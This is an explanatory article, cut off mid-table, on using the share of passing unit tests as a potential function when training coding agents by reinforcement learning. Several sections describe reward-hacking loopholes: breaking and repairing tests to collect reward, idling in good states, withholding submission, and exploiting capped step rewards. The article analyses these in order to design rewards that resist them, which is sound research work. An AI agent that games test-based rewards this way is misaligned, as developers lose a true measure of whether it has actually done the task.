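# Test-pass fractions as potential functions in training software-engineering agents

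## How coding agents are trained against unit tests

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to read files, run commands and edit code. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and each training update makes the actions from better attempts more likely. An attempt usually counts as better if the finished code passes a set of unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. In the most common scheme, the agent receives a single reward at the end of the attempt, and only if every required test passes. The pass fraction, which is the share of required tests that pass, is a finer measure because it has a value for every intermediate version of the code. It can therefore serve as a potential function, a score of the current state that is used to reward the agent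 when the score rises and penalise it when the score falls.

### One task, from issue to submission

The usual task format comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the project's repository (its full set of files) as it stood before the developers addressed the issue. The agent has to change the code to resolve the issue.

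*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) includes the full text of one such task, a bug in DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user built a dataset of ten rows, dropped the first row, wrote the result back and checked the dataset's shape. The library still returned ten rows. The bug report includes the code that triggers the bug and the expected output, and says the fix is probably simple.

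A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at a task, from the first action to submission or the end of its budget. The agent starts with the issue text and a private copy of the repository. In Golubev and colleagues' set-up, each turn consists of some written reasoning and exactly one command, which can be an ordinary shell command, a search, an edit that replaces a range of lines, or "submit", which ends the rollout. After every other command, the environment returns the output, such as a file listing or an error trace, and the agent takes its next turn. The instructions recommend writing a script that reproduces the bug, editing the source code, and then running the script again. They forbid the agent to modify the existing tests or add new ones to the repository. For DeepChem, the developers' fix was a single added line that sets a flag after the library overwrites part of the dataset.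 The agent doesn't have to find that line, because grading depends only on what the code does.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades an agent by extracting its edits as a patch (a list of changed lines), applying the patch to the original repository and running two classes of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail in the original repository and should pass once the task is done. Pass-to-pass tests pass in the original repository and should still pass afterwards; a change that makes one fail is called a regression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the fail-to-pass tests come from the developers' own fix and that the agent sees neither class. The agent can run the repository's existing tests and write its own scripts, but it has to infer from the issue what the grading tests will check.

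DeepChem's task has one fail-to-pass test, which repeats the user's steps and checks for nine rows, and no pass-to-pass tests, so its pass fraction can only be 0 or 1. By contrast, *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that most issues in the training collection R2E-Gym have far more pass-to-pass than fail-to-pass tests.

Hidden tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower, since the audit focused on suspicious cases, but an agent that trains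 on tasks like these will sometimes receive no reward for correct work.

### The all-pass reward

Write oₜ = 1 if required test t passes on the final code and oₜ = 0 if it fails. With m required tests, the all-pass reward is the product

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ,

which equals 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues call this the standard recipe for training software-engineering agents. There are alternatives (a few systems reward similarity to the developers' patch, which spares them the cost of running tests), but Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, recommend test execution as the primary reward for issue-fixing wherever a repository has usable tests.

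In SWE-Master, a representative system, Song and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter open model to imitate successful rollouts by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with the all-pass reward. Each update used four rollouts for each of 32 problems, with up to 150 turns per rollout. The model solved 57.8% of the 500 human-screened problems in SWE-bench Verified after imitation and 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

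Early in SWE-Master's reinforcement learning, about 20% of rollouts ran out of budget without submitting, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting its own tests. These rollouts all scored 0, although 24.3% of them had already resolved the issue. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues then graded the repository as it stood at the cut-off and gave half the reward if every test passed. A rollout can now score 0, 0.5 or 1, but a patch that fails a single required test still scores 0.

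### From rewards to updates

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything about the environment at a given moment, including the files, source code and running processes. The agent observes only the output of its own commands. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next command given the history so far. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the rollout. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can shrink later rewards by multiplying them by γ once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away counts as about 0.61. Golubev and colleagues do not discount rewards, and since every reward before the last step is zero, the return equals the final test result.

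What drives the update is the advantage, the number by which training raises or lowers the probability of an action, measured against a baseline. A reward of 1 means little by itself: on an easy task it is ordinary, on a hard one remarkable. Two widely used methods get the baseline by running a group of G rollouts on the same task and comparing them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, set the two formulas side by side. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

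Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / σ.

The leave-one-out method (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts and does not divide:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards.

In practice GRPO also adds a tiny constant to σ, so that the division works when all rewards are equal. For a group of four:

| Rewards | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
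| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.1, −0.03, −0.03, −0.03 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The middle row cannot occur under the all-pass reward, but it becomes common once the reward gives partial credit. GRPO rescales a reward difference of 0.1 to have the same effect as a difference of 1, whereas RLOO leaves it small. The choice between the two methods therefore matters much more for graded rewards than for pass-or-fail ones. Song and colleagues call their algorithm GRPO, but their advantage is in effect RLOO's. They use the leave-one-out baseline and omit the division by the standard deviation, because they expect that division to bias updates according to how much results vary on each task. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a method that credits progress at individual steps, also starts from the RLOO advantage.

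### Why one final reward is sparse

When all G rollouts in a group fail, as in the last row of the table, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If the agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, independently, this happens with probability (1−p)^G. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with groups of eight, this happens to 66% of groups at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. Groups in which every rollout succeeds also contribute nothing, but they are very rare on hard tasks.

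A respectable average success rate can still leave many groups in which every rollout fails. Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning began at a mean reward of about 0.35. If every task had a success probability p of 0.35, only 18% of groups of four would fail entirely. But tasks differ widely in difficulty. When Song and colleagues ran between 3 and 12 rollouts on each of their candidate issues, most issues were solved every time or failed every time. Because the probability that all G rollouts in a group fail, (1−p)^G, is a convex function of p, any spread of difficulty around a given average produces more all-fail groups than uniform difficulty would.

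The common remedy is to discard the useless data. Song and colleagues kept only issues with both successful and failed attempts for their imitation data, and matched the reinforcement-learning data to it. Golubev and colleagues dropped rollouts with zero advantage and, before their second training stage, removed every task the agent had never solved. Filtering saves computation during updates, but the dropped rollouts have already required model calls and test runs. Filtering also removes the tasks that the agent has yet to learn.

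*What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench problems. After 146 updates, training was stable, but the average reward was flat and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Partial credit can run into the same problem, since a reward for passing some of the tests would also have been zero in the other 95%.

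Sparse rewards cause a second problem, even when a group contains both successes and failures. The all-pass reward is one number for the whole rollout, and both GRPO and RLOO, in their basic form, apply the resulting advantage to every token the model wrote. Suppose an agent finds the bug on turn 5, fixes it on turn 12 and breaks an unrelated function on turn 30, so it scores 0. If another rollout in its group succeeded, training makes all of the agent's actions less likely, including the correct fix, by as much as it does for a rollout that never opened the right file. Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions deserve the reward or the blame. Golubev and colleagues describe it as a fundamental open difficulty of their method, and list intermediate rewards for passing a subset of the tests among the possible remedies.

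### Reward shaping and its danger

Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping, and it is much older than language models. A well-known problem with it is that the agent can collect the added reward instead of doing the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a case from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around the starting point, since it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

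A poorly designed test-based reward can encourage the same behaviour. Suppose a task has ten required tests, and the agent earns 0.1 each time a failing test starts passing but loses nothing when a passing test starts failing. The agent can then fix a test, undo the fix and fix it again. Fixing the same test ten times earns as much as the all-pass reward, even though the other nine tests still fail.

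Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of added reward that closes this loophole. Assign to each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s', add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward. They proved that, whatever function one picks for Φ, the policies that are best with the added reward are the same ones that are best without it, given a condition on the value of Φ once the episode is over. Any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task. With the pass fraction as Φ and γ = 1, the agent in the ten-test example gains 0.1 for the fix and pays 0.1 for undoing it, so a round trip earns nothing however often the agent repeats it.

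## Turning the share of passing tests into a potential

The all-pass reward multiplies the results of the m required tests, whereas the pass fraction averages them. If oₜ now stands for the result of test t in any state s, and not only on the final code, the potential is

Φ(s) = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₘ) / m.

Φ equals 1 exactly when the all-pass reward would be 1, but it also has a value for every intermediate version of the code the agent produces. It depends only on how many tests pass, so two repositories with quite different code can have the same potential. With γ = 1, the reward for a step is the change in potential, Φ(s') − Φ(s).

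### A rollout with twenty tests

Suppose a task has 20 required tests, of which 4 are fail-to-pass and 16 are pass-to-pass. Sixteen tests pass at the start, so Φ begins at 0.80 before the agent has done anything. The agent then makes four edits:

| Edit | Tests passing afterwards | Φ afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes two of the failing tests | 18 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Refactors a shared module, which breaks five pass-to-pass tests | 13 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
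| Repairs the module | 18 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| Fixes the last two failing tests | 20 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The rewards sum to 0.20, which is the final potential minus the starting one. This holds for any path. In the sum (0.90 − 0.80) + (0.65 − 0.90) + (0.90 − 0.65) + (1.00 − 0.90), every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only 1.00 − 0.80 remains. An agent that skipped the refactoring and fixed the four tests in two edits would also earn 0.20. (The sum stops just before submission. The terminal potential, which is the value of Φ after the episode ends, matters as well, and policy invariance depends on it.)

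The pass fraction gives the agent more feedback than a single final reward does, but most turns in a real rollout still earn 0 because actions such as reading a file or running a search don't change the test results. In one training run in *SWE-MILE*, only 38,330 of 455,362 turns changed the repository, or about one in twelve.

If a developer adds up the step rewards and gives each rollout only the total, that total is the final pass fraction minus a constant, because every rollout of a task starts from the same repository. GRPO and RLOO both subtract a group average, which removes the constant, so the advantages are the same as if the developer had rewarded the pass fraction once at the end. The step rewards therefore add information only if training credits them to particular steps.

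Good work can cause a temporary loss like the one in the example. When a developer renames a function and then updates the code that calls it, many tests fail between the two steps. Hu and colleagues generate synthetic tasks with a known correct solution path, and accept a task only if its potential rises steadily to 1 along that path. This isn't guaranteed in ordinary repositories, where an edit that leaves a syntax error in a central file can take Φ from 0.90 to 0 in one step, even if the agent is halfway through the right fix. When the reward is the change in Φ, the agent recovers all of that loss once the tests pass again.

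Hu and colleagues object to using test-pass fractions to measure progress because the fractions reflect only what the final tests check and don't capture regressions. The objection about regressions is right for a fraction computed once, at the end of a rollout, but not for one measured after every edit, as the −0.25 in the example shows. The objection about what the tests check holds for both. In the DeepChem task, which has a single required test, Φ stays at 0 until the fix is complete, so an agent that has found the faulty function earns no more than one that is still looking in the wrong file.

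### Paying only for gains, or for the level

The 0.25 penalty, though it may seem harsh for a refactoring that turns out fine, keeps the agent from gaining reward by breaking tests and repairing them. If the reward counted gains but ignored losses, the same path would earn 0.10 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.45, while the direct route would still earn 0.20. Breaking five tests and repairing them would more than double the reward, and each further round trip would add another 0.25. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rider found the same loophole.

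The agent can earn reward by breaking and repairing its code, even though it cannot see the grading tests. Deleting an import from a central file makes most of the hidden tests fail, and restoring the line makes them pass again. If Φ starts at 0.90 and the break makes every test fail, the repair earns 0.90. Training would reinforce this habit even if the agent never planned it, because a model that happens to break and fix its code while debugging would collect more reward than one that avoids breaking it.

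A more careful version rewards the agent only when Φ exceeds its highest earlier value in the rollout. Round trips then earn nothing, and both routes in the example earn 0.20. But this version doesn't penalize regressions. An agent that fixes two tests, breaks five and submits keeps its 0.10, although the repository is worse than when it started. The reward for the next edit also depends on the rollout's history, so it can't be determined from the current repository alone.

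The other obvious alternative is to use Φ itself as the reward after every step. The four edits then earn 0.90 + 0.65 + 0.90 + 1.00 = 3.45. The direct route earns 0.90 + 1.00 = 1.90, so the better solution earns less simply because it is shorter. An agent that fixes two tests and then lists the same directory three times earns 4 × 0.90 = 3.60, more than either complete solution. It would earn more than the direct route even if that route also received an all-pass reward of 1. The agent doesn't have to fix anything, since leaving the repository untouched earns 0.80 per turn, or 120 over 150 turns.

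An experiment by Hu and colleagues gives some evidence of lingering. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on a potential that compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate results, rather than with tests. When they rewarded each turn with the level of the potential instead of its change, rollouts grew longer, and more of them filled the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can process) before the agent submitted. However, the two versions also assigned credit differently. The version that used the level credited each turn with only its own reward, whereas the version that used the change credited each turn with all the rewards that followed. Hu and colleagues attribute the longer rollouts to both differences. Longer rollouts would still be expected from rewarding the level, because a turn that does nothing in a good state receives as much reward as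 the turn that reached that state.

### What a discount factor changes

With a discount factor below 1, the shaping formula of Ng, Harada and Russell multiplies the new potential by γ before subtracting the old one. For γ = 0.9, the first edit earns 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.01. The other steps change as follows:

| Step | Reward with γ = 1 | Reward with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ from 0.80 to 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.010 |
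| Φ from 0.90 to 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.315 |
| Φ from 0.65 to 0.90 | +0.25 | +0.160 |
| Φ from 0.90 to 1.00 | +0.10 | 0.000 |
| No change at Φ = 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.090 |

A step that changes nothing earns γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ, which is a small loss whenever Φ is positive. When Φ is 0.90, the loss is 0.09. Every other step includes a similar loss, which is why the edit that completes the task appears to earn nothing. Fixing one test at the start, which raises Φ from 0.80 to 0.85, earns a reward of −0.035.

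Even with a negative shaping reward, the fix is still favored over doing nothing, because the agent's choice depends on how an action compares with the others available in the same state. Doing nothing at 0.80 gives a shaping reward of −0.08, which is 0.045 lower than the reward for the fix. In general, both options subtract the same Φ(s), so their shaping rewards differ by γ times the difference between the potentials of the states they lead to.

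Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that adjust rewards during training, gives the discounted form of the cancelling sum. After T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first state, s_T is the last, and each reward is discounted by its delay. For the four edits this is 0.9⁴ × 1.00 − 0.80 = −0.144. Adding up the discounted entries in the table gives the same number.

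Bahrpeyma also points out that single steps in a loop through the same states can earn a positive shaping reward, although such loops are commonly said to generate none. Here, the repair earns +0.160. But the agent cannot profit from the loop as a whole. Breaking the code and repairing it, from 0.90 to 0.65 and back, earns −0.315 + 0.9 × 0.160 = −0.171, the same as spending two turns at 0.90 without changing anything (−0.090 − 0.9 × 0.090 = −0.171).

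The penalty for unchanged steps can add up in long rollouts, even with a discount factor much closer to 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that spends 50 turns reading code at Φ = 0.80 receives a discounted total of about −0.32 in shaping reward, while completing the whole task raises the potential by only 0.20. Difficult bugs often require careful reading, and an update rule that credited each turn only with its immediate reward would discourage it.

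Developers can avoid this by shifting the potential so that it starts at zero. Subtracting a constant c from Φ everywhere adds (1 − γ)c to the reward for each step. If c is the starting pass fraction, the agent isn't penalized for reading before its first edit. When γ = 1, the shift has no effect because the constant cancels. *SWE-MILE* and Hu and colleagues both reward the undiscounted change in potential and start their potentials at zero.

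### Separating repairs from regressions

The 20-test example makes the pass fraction look more useful than it is on many real tasks, because a fifth of its tests are fail-to-pass. Many real tasks have closer to 4 fail-to-pass tests and 200 pass-to-pass tests. Φ then starts at 200/204, or about 0.98, and solving the task raises it by less than 0.02. Each test counts for 1/204, or about 0.005, whichever class it belongs to.

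Xu and colleagues argue that this discourages agents from making changes, because most of the reward comes from preserving behaviour that already works, and the possible loss from regressions is far larger than the possible gain from the requested change. An agent that fixes all four failing tests and breaks five others ends up with a lower potential than one that edits nothing. *SWE-MILE* objects that a large suite dilutes the penalty for a single regression until it is barely noticeable. Both objections are fair, because one broken test lowers the potential very little, but a handful can cancel everything the agent could gain.

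*SWE-MILE* therefore measures the two classes separately. Let p be the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and let b be the fraction of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. Let a be 1 if at least one pass-to-pass test fails, and 0 otherwise. Its test-based potential is

Φ = p − 0.1a − 0.5b.

At the start p, a and b are all 0, so Φ is 0. When every fail-to-pass test passes and nothing has regressed, Φ is 1. The term 0.1a guarantees that any regression costs something noticeable, however large the suite, while 0.5b makes the penalty grow with the damage. If the agent breaks tests before it has fixed any, Φ becomes negative. (A task like DeepChem's, with no pass-to-pass tests, leaves b as zero divided by zero, and the natural choice is to set it to 0.)

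On the 20-test path, the first edit fixes two of the four failing tests and raises this potential from 0 to 0.50. The refactoring breaks 5 of the 16 pass-to-pass tests, so b is 0.3125 and Φ falls to about 0.24. The repair restores Φ to 0.50, and the last edit raises it to 1. The first and last edits now earn 0.50 each instead of 0.10, while the loss from the refactoring barely changes, from 0.25 to about 0.26.

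The change is much greater for the task with 4 fail-to-pass and 200 pass-to-pass tests:

| Change to the repository | Plain pass fraction | *SWE-MILE* |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one fail-to-pass test | +0.005 | +0.25 |
| Break one pass-to-pass test, with none broken before | −0.005 | −0.1025 |
| Break a second pass-to-pass test | −0.005 | −0.0025 |
| Fix all four, break none | +0.020 | +1.00 |
| Fix all four, break five | −0.005 | +0.89 |
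| Fix all four, break all 200 | −0.961 | +0.40 |

The penalty for the first regression rises about 21-fold, from 0.005 to 0.1025, while the reward for a fix rises about 51-fold. As a result, one broken test cancels about two fifths of a fix under *SWE-MILE*'s potential, compared with a whole fix under the plain fraction. This ratio depends on the task, because a fix is worth 1 divided by the number of fail-to-pass tests, while the fixed part of the penalty stays at 0.1. With 200 pass-to-pass tests and ten or more fail-to-pass tests, the penalty for a first regression is larger than the reward for a fix.

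After the first regression, further ones lower the potential very little. The second broken test lowers it by 0.0025, half the drop under the plain fraction and a hundredth of the gain from a fix. The potential therefore gives an agent that has already broken something little reason to avoid breaking more. Repairing one of several broken tests raises the potential equally little, and the 0.1 comes back only when the last of them passes.

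The total penalty also cannot exceed 0.6, so a repository in which the requested feature works and every existing test fails scores 0.40, well above the untouched original at 0. This extreme is unlikely, since an edit that breaks everything else will usually break the new feature too. Milder cases are quite plausible. For example, an edit that fixes one test but causes three regressions scores 0.1425. Whether that is a defect depends on the potential's purpose. The potential encourages the agent to attempt the change, which Xu and colleagues found the plain fraction discouraged, while the all-pass reward still requires a clean result.

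One comparison method that Xu and colleagues tested takes the harmonic mean of the two pass rates, 2fq/(f + q), where f is the fail-to-pass rate and q the pass-to-pass rate. They used it as a reward, but it would also serve as a potential. Like *SWE-MILE*'s formula, it is 0 at the start and 1 at the end. It also falls to 0 when every pass-to-pass test fails, even if every fail-to-pass test passes, so the loss from breaking tests is no longer capped. But with all four fixes in place, breaking one of 200 tests lowers the potential by only 0.0025, which brings back the dilution that *SWE-MILE*'s formula was meant to prevent.

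*WEAVE* (2026), which builds linked coding tasks from the history of real projects, similarly splits the reward for the final patch. This reward adds the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that pass, subtracts a penalty for regressions, and includes terms for solving the whole task and for completing its parts in a consistent order. It scores only the finished patch, so it doesn't change if the agent breaks something and repairs it along the way.

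*SWE-MILE* multiplies its test potential by 0.2 before using it in training. In the task with 204 tests, one fix then earns a reward of 0.05, the first regression brings a penalty of 0.0205, and a complete solution earns 0.2 in total. The final pass-or-fail result contributes an advantage of between −1 and 1, so the step rewards are modest by comparison. *SWE-MILE* also adds a second potential, with a weight of 0.05, for the share of relevant files the agent has seen. A file counts as 0.2 once its path appears in search results and as 1 once the agent has read its contents.

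### Writing a whole repository

*SWE-MILE* also trains agents to write complete software packages from a specification. The agent usually starts from an empty repository, and hundreds or even thousands of acceptance tests check the result. Few or none of them pass at the start, so there is no large group of pass-to-pass tests to separate out, but dilution is still a problem. If a task has 1,000 tests and a new function makes two of them pass, the pass fraction rises by 0.002, and a weight of 0.1 would turn that into a reward of 0.0002. Compared with a final reward of 1, this would have little effect on the update.

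For these tasks *SWE-MILE* uses the raw count,

Φ = M − M₀,

where M is the number of acceptance tests that pass now and M₀ the number that passed at the start. With the weight of 0.1, each additional passing test is worth 0.1 whether the suite has 100 tests or 2,000. The same new function now earns 0.2. Subtracting M₀ has no effect on the rewards, which depend only on changes, but it makes the potential start at 0 even when the repository comes with some working code.

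The raw count can produce much larger rewards than the fraction, because it can rise by thousands over a rollout while the fraction can rise by at most 1. Completing a 1,000-test package from nothing would give 100 in step rewards, a hundred times the final reward for getting everything right. A single edit can produce much of that total, since adding one missing file may let hundreds of tests run for the first time. *SWE-MILE* caps the reward gained or lost at each step, with a looser cap on losses, so its rewards for whole repositories are no longer exact differences in potential.

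## What keeps the best policy unchanged, and what happens at submission

Rewarding exact changes in the pass fraction stops the agent from gaining reward by breaking tests and then repairing them. That alone doesn't keep the best policy unchanged, because the total shaping reward still depends on the final state of the repository. The terminal potential, which is the value of Φ after the rollout ends, determines whether this dependence remains.

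### Why the potential cancels

Label the states of a rollout s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where sₙ is the state in which the rollout ends. Let Gₜ be the return from step t under the original reward, and let G′ₜ be the return that also counts the shaping rewards. From step t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + γ[γΦ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + …

As in the 20-test example, every potential between the first and the last cancels, so

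G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ) + γⁿ⁻ᵗΦ(sₙ).

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives this equation for a whole episode. If the terminal potential Φ(sₙ) is zero, it reduces to

G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ).

The agent can't influence Φ(sₜ), because it is already in state sₜ when it chooses its next action. Suppose Φ(sₜ) is 0.90, and one edit leads to a complete solution 60% of the time and another 40%. With γ = 1, the all-pass reward makes them worth 0.60 and 0.40. Shaping subtracts 0.90 from both, which gives −0.30 and −0.50, so the first edit is still better by 0.20.

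Every rollout of a task starts in s₀, so shaping also lowers every policy's expected return by Φ(s₀). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this preserves the order of all policies, not only which one is best. Preserving the full order is more useful for coding agents, because training compares imperfect policies and rarely gets near the best one. Multiplying Φ by a weight λ doesn't change the argument, because λΦ is also a potential.

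The guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for example by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the problem.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that in tasks that never end, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Coding rollouts, however, do end (after at most 150 turns in SWE-Master), and with γ = 1 the term is not discounted.

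### Submission takes the potential back

With a terminal potential of zero, the submission step moves from the potential of the final repository to 0. When γ = 1, submission therefore earns −Φ on top of the all-pass reward. In the task with 20 tests, 16 of which pass at the start, three possible endings compare as follows:

| Repository at submission | Shaping before submission | Shaping at submission | All-pass reward | Total |
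|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, Φ = 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Two of four tests fixed, Φ = 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.80 |
| All four tests fixed, Φ = 1.00 | +0.20 | −1.00 | 1 | +0.20 |

A complete solution beats either failure by exactly 1, as it would under the all-pass reward alone. The agent that fixes two tests earns 0.10 along the way and loses it at submission, so a partial fix is worth no more than doing nothing. Each ordinary step likewise subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the last state to subtract its potential, so that potential must be set to zero.

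Grześ gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. An agent in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, so it is the right choice. With shaping, the first earns 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the wrong choice looks better whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

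Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the final step instead. The 2017 paper explains that this fails because the two paths can already differ in potential one step before the end, and nothing then removes the difference. This mistake is easy to repeat with coding agents because the "submit" command edits no files. A program that runs the tests before and after it will find no change and give a shaping reward of 0, so the agent keeps the potential of its final repository. To get the guarantee, the developer has to subtract that potential explicitly at submission.

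With γ = 1, any constant terminal potential works as well as zero, because it adds the same amount to every rollout. With γ below 1, a constant c adds γⁿc to a rollout of n steps. If c is positive, this amount is larger for shorter rollouts, which rewards the agent for submitting early. A developer who shifts the potential to start at zero, to avoid penalising the agent for reading code, should still set the terminal value to exactly 0 after the shift.

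### Rollouts that run out of budget

Grześ counts any state in which a rollout stops as terminal, even if it stops only because of a step limit. The potential must therefore also be subtracted from the reward when an agent runs out of turns or tokens.

If the developer subtracts the potential only when the agent submits, the agent never has a reason to submit. In the 20-test task, an agent that has fixed two tests gets a total of −0.80 if it submits and +0.10 if it keeps listing directories until its budget runs out. With a complete solution, the total is +0.20 either way, because the all-pass reward of 1 offsets the subtracted potential. If the agent has any doubt about its solution, its expected total is higher if it doesn't submit.

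Running out of budget wasn't rare in SWE-Master's early training. To address this, Song and colleagues give half the reward for an unsubmitted solution that passes every test. This is compatible with strict shaping because it changes the original reward, and shaping with a terminal potential of zero then preserves the order of policies under the new reward.

### Hidden tests, changing potentials and capped rewards

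The proof treats Φ as a function of the full state, but the agent can't see the grading tests and so doesn't know Φ. This alone doesn't break the result, because the cancelling sum holds for each rollout separately, whether or not the agent can see the numbers in it. Several hidden states may be consistent with the agent's history of commands and outputs, but its next action can't change which of them it is already in. Shaping therefore lowers the expected return of every available action by the same amount, the average of Φ over those states. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko with extending potential-based shaping to problems of this kind in 2016.

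If the agent saw its pass fraction during the rollout, it could use the hidden tests to guide its search. This would change the task as well as the reward.

The potential may also change during training, for instance when a developer repairs a faulty test or gives some tests more weight. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if each reward uses the potentials as they stood when the agent visited the states. The potential becomes Φ(s, t), a function of the state and the time, and the shaping reward becomes

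γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. The same sum cancels, and the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀, t₀). Devlin and Kudenko sum over sequences that never end, so a coding rollout still needs a terminal potential of zero. Grześ confirms that the result for episodes holds for changing potentials as well.

The developer has to store each measured value and reuse it. Suppose the agent reaches a repository that scores 0.90, and a change in the weights then lowers its score to 0.85. The next reward must still subtract 0.90, because measuring the old state again and subtracting 0.85 would leave an extra 0.05 in the total. Storing the value also means that a wrong reading from a flaky test cancels one step later, although it can still misdirect credit in the meantime.

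Capping the step rewards breaks the proof, because a capped change no longer cancels against later ones. When *SWE-MILE* trains agents to write whole repositories, it counts at most three newly passing tests and six newly failing ones per step, each worth 0.1. An agent that breaks nine tests in one edit therefore loses 0.6. If it then repairs them three at a time, it earns 0.3 for each repair, or 0.9 in total. The repository ends up as it was, and the agent has gained 0.3. The higher cap on losses reduces this gain but doesn't eliminate it. An agent would have to stumble on this pattern to learn it, but it could do so by deleting a module and rewriting it function by function, which is a fairly ordinary way to refactor code.

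### Keeping the final potential on purpose

Suppose the developer doesn't charge for the potential at the end. With γ = 1 and a weight of λ on the shaping rewards, the expected total is

P(all required tests pass) + λE[Φ(final)] − λΦ(s₀),

where E[Φ(final)] is the average potential of the final repository. The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't matter. What remains is the all-pass reward plus partial credit for the final pass fraction.

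Hu and colleagues choose this objective deliberately. In TEV, they set λ = 0.25 and start the potential at zero, so a rollout that passes the final check earns 1.25 and any other rollout earns 0.25 times its final potential. A rollout that runs out of budget also earns only 0.25 times its final potential, even if its work is complete. Under this rule, submitting never lowers the agent's reward, and submitting a complete solution raises it by 1. They keep the final potential because setting it to zero would again give every rollout the same reward in groups where all rollouts fail.

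*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also leaves the terminal potentials in place, giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged for faster learning. One of its examples is a task that gives no reward until the agent reaches a single goal state, much as the all-pass reward gives none until every test passes.

TEV keeps part of the guarantee. A rollout that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, so no failure can outscore a success. Hu and colleagues conclude that the same deterministic policies are best under both objectives. But the ranking of policies that succeed only some of the time can change.

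On a hard task, a bold policy might attempt the full solution, which works 15% of the time and otherwise leaves a repository with Φ = 0. Its expected reward is 0.15 × 1.25 = 0.1875. A cautious policy that always stops at Φ = 0.9 never solves the task, but its expected reward is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so training would favour it. The expected rewards are equal when the bold policy succeeds 0.225/1.25 = 18% of the time.

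Hu and colleagues derive a general limit. With a weight of λ, the less successful policy can come out ahead only if the two success rates differ by less than λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 for λ = 0.25. Reaching this limit takes an extreme case, in which the cautious policy's failures are almost complete and the bold policy's failures are worth nothing. The next table gives the success rate that the bold policy needs in order to match a cautious one that always stops at 0.9:

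| λ | Bold failures end at Φ = 0 | Bold failures end at Φ = 0.5 |
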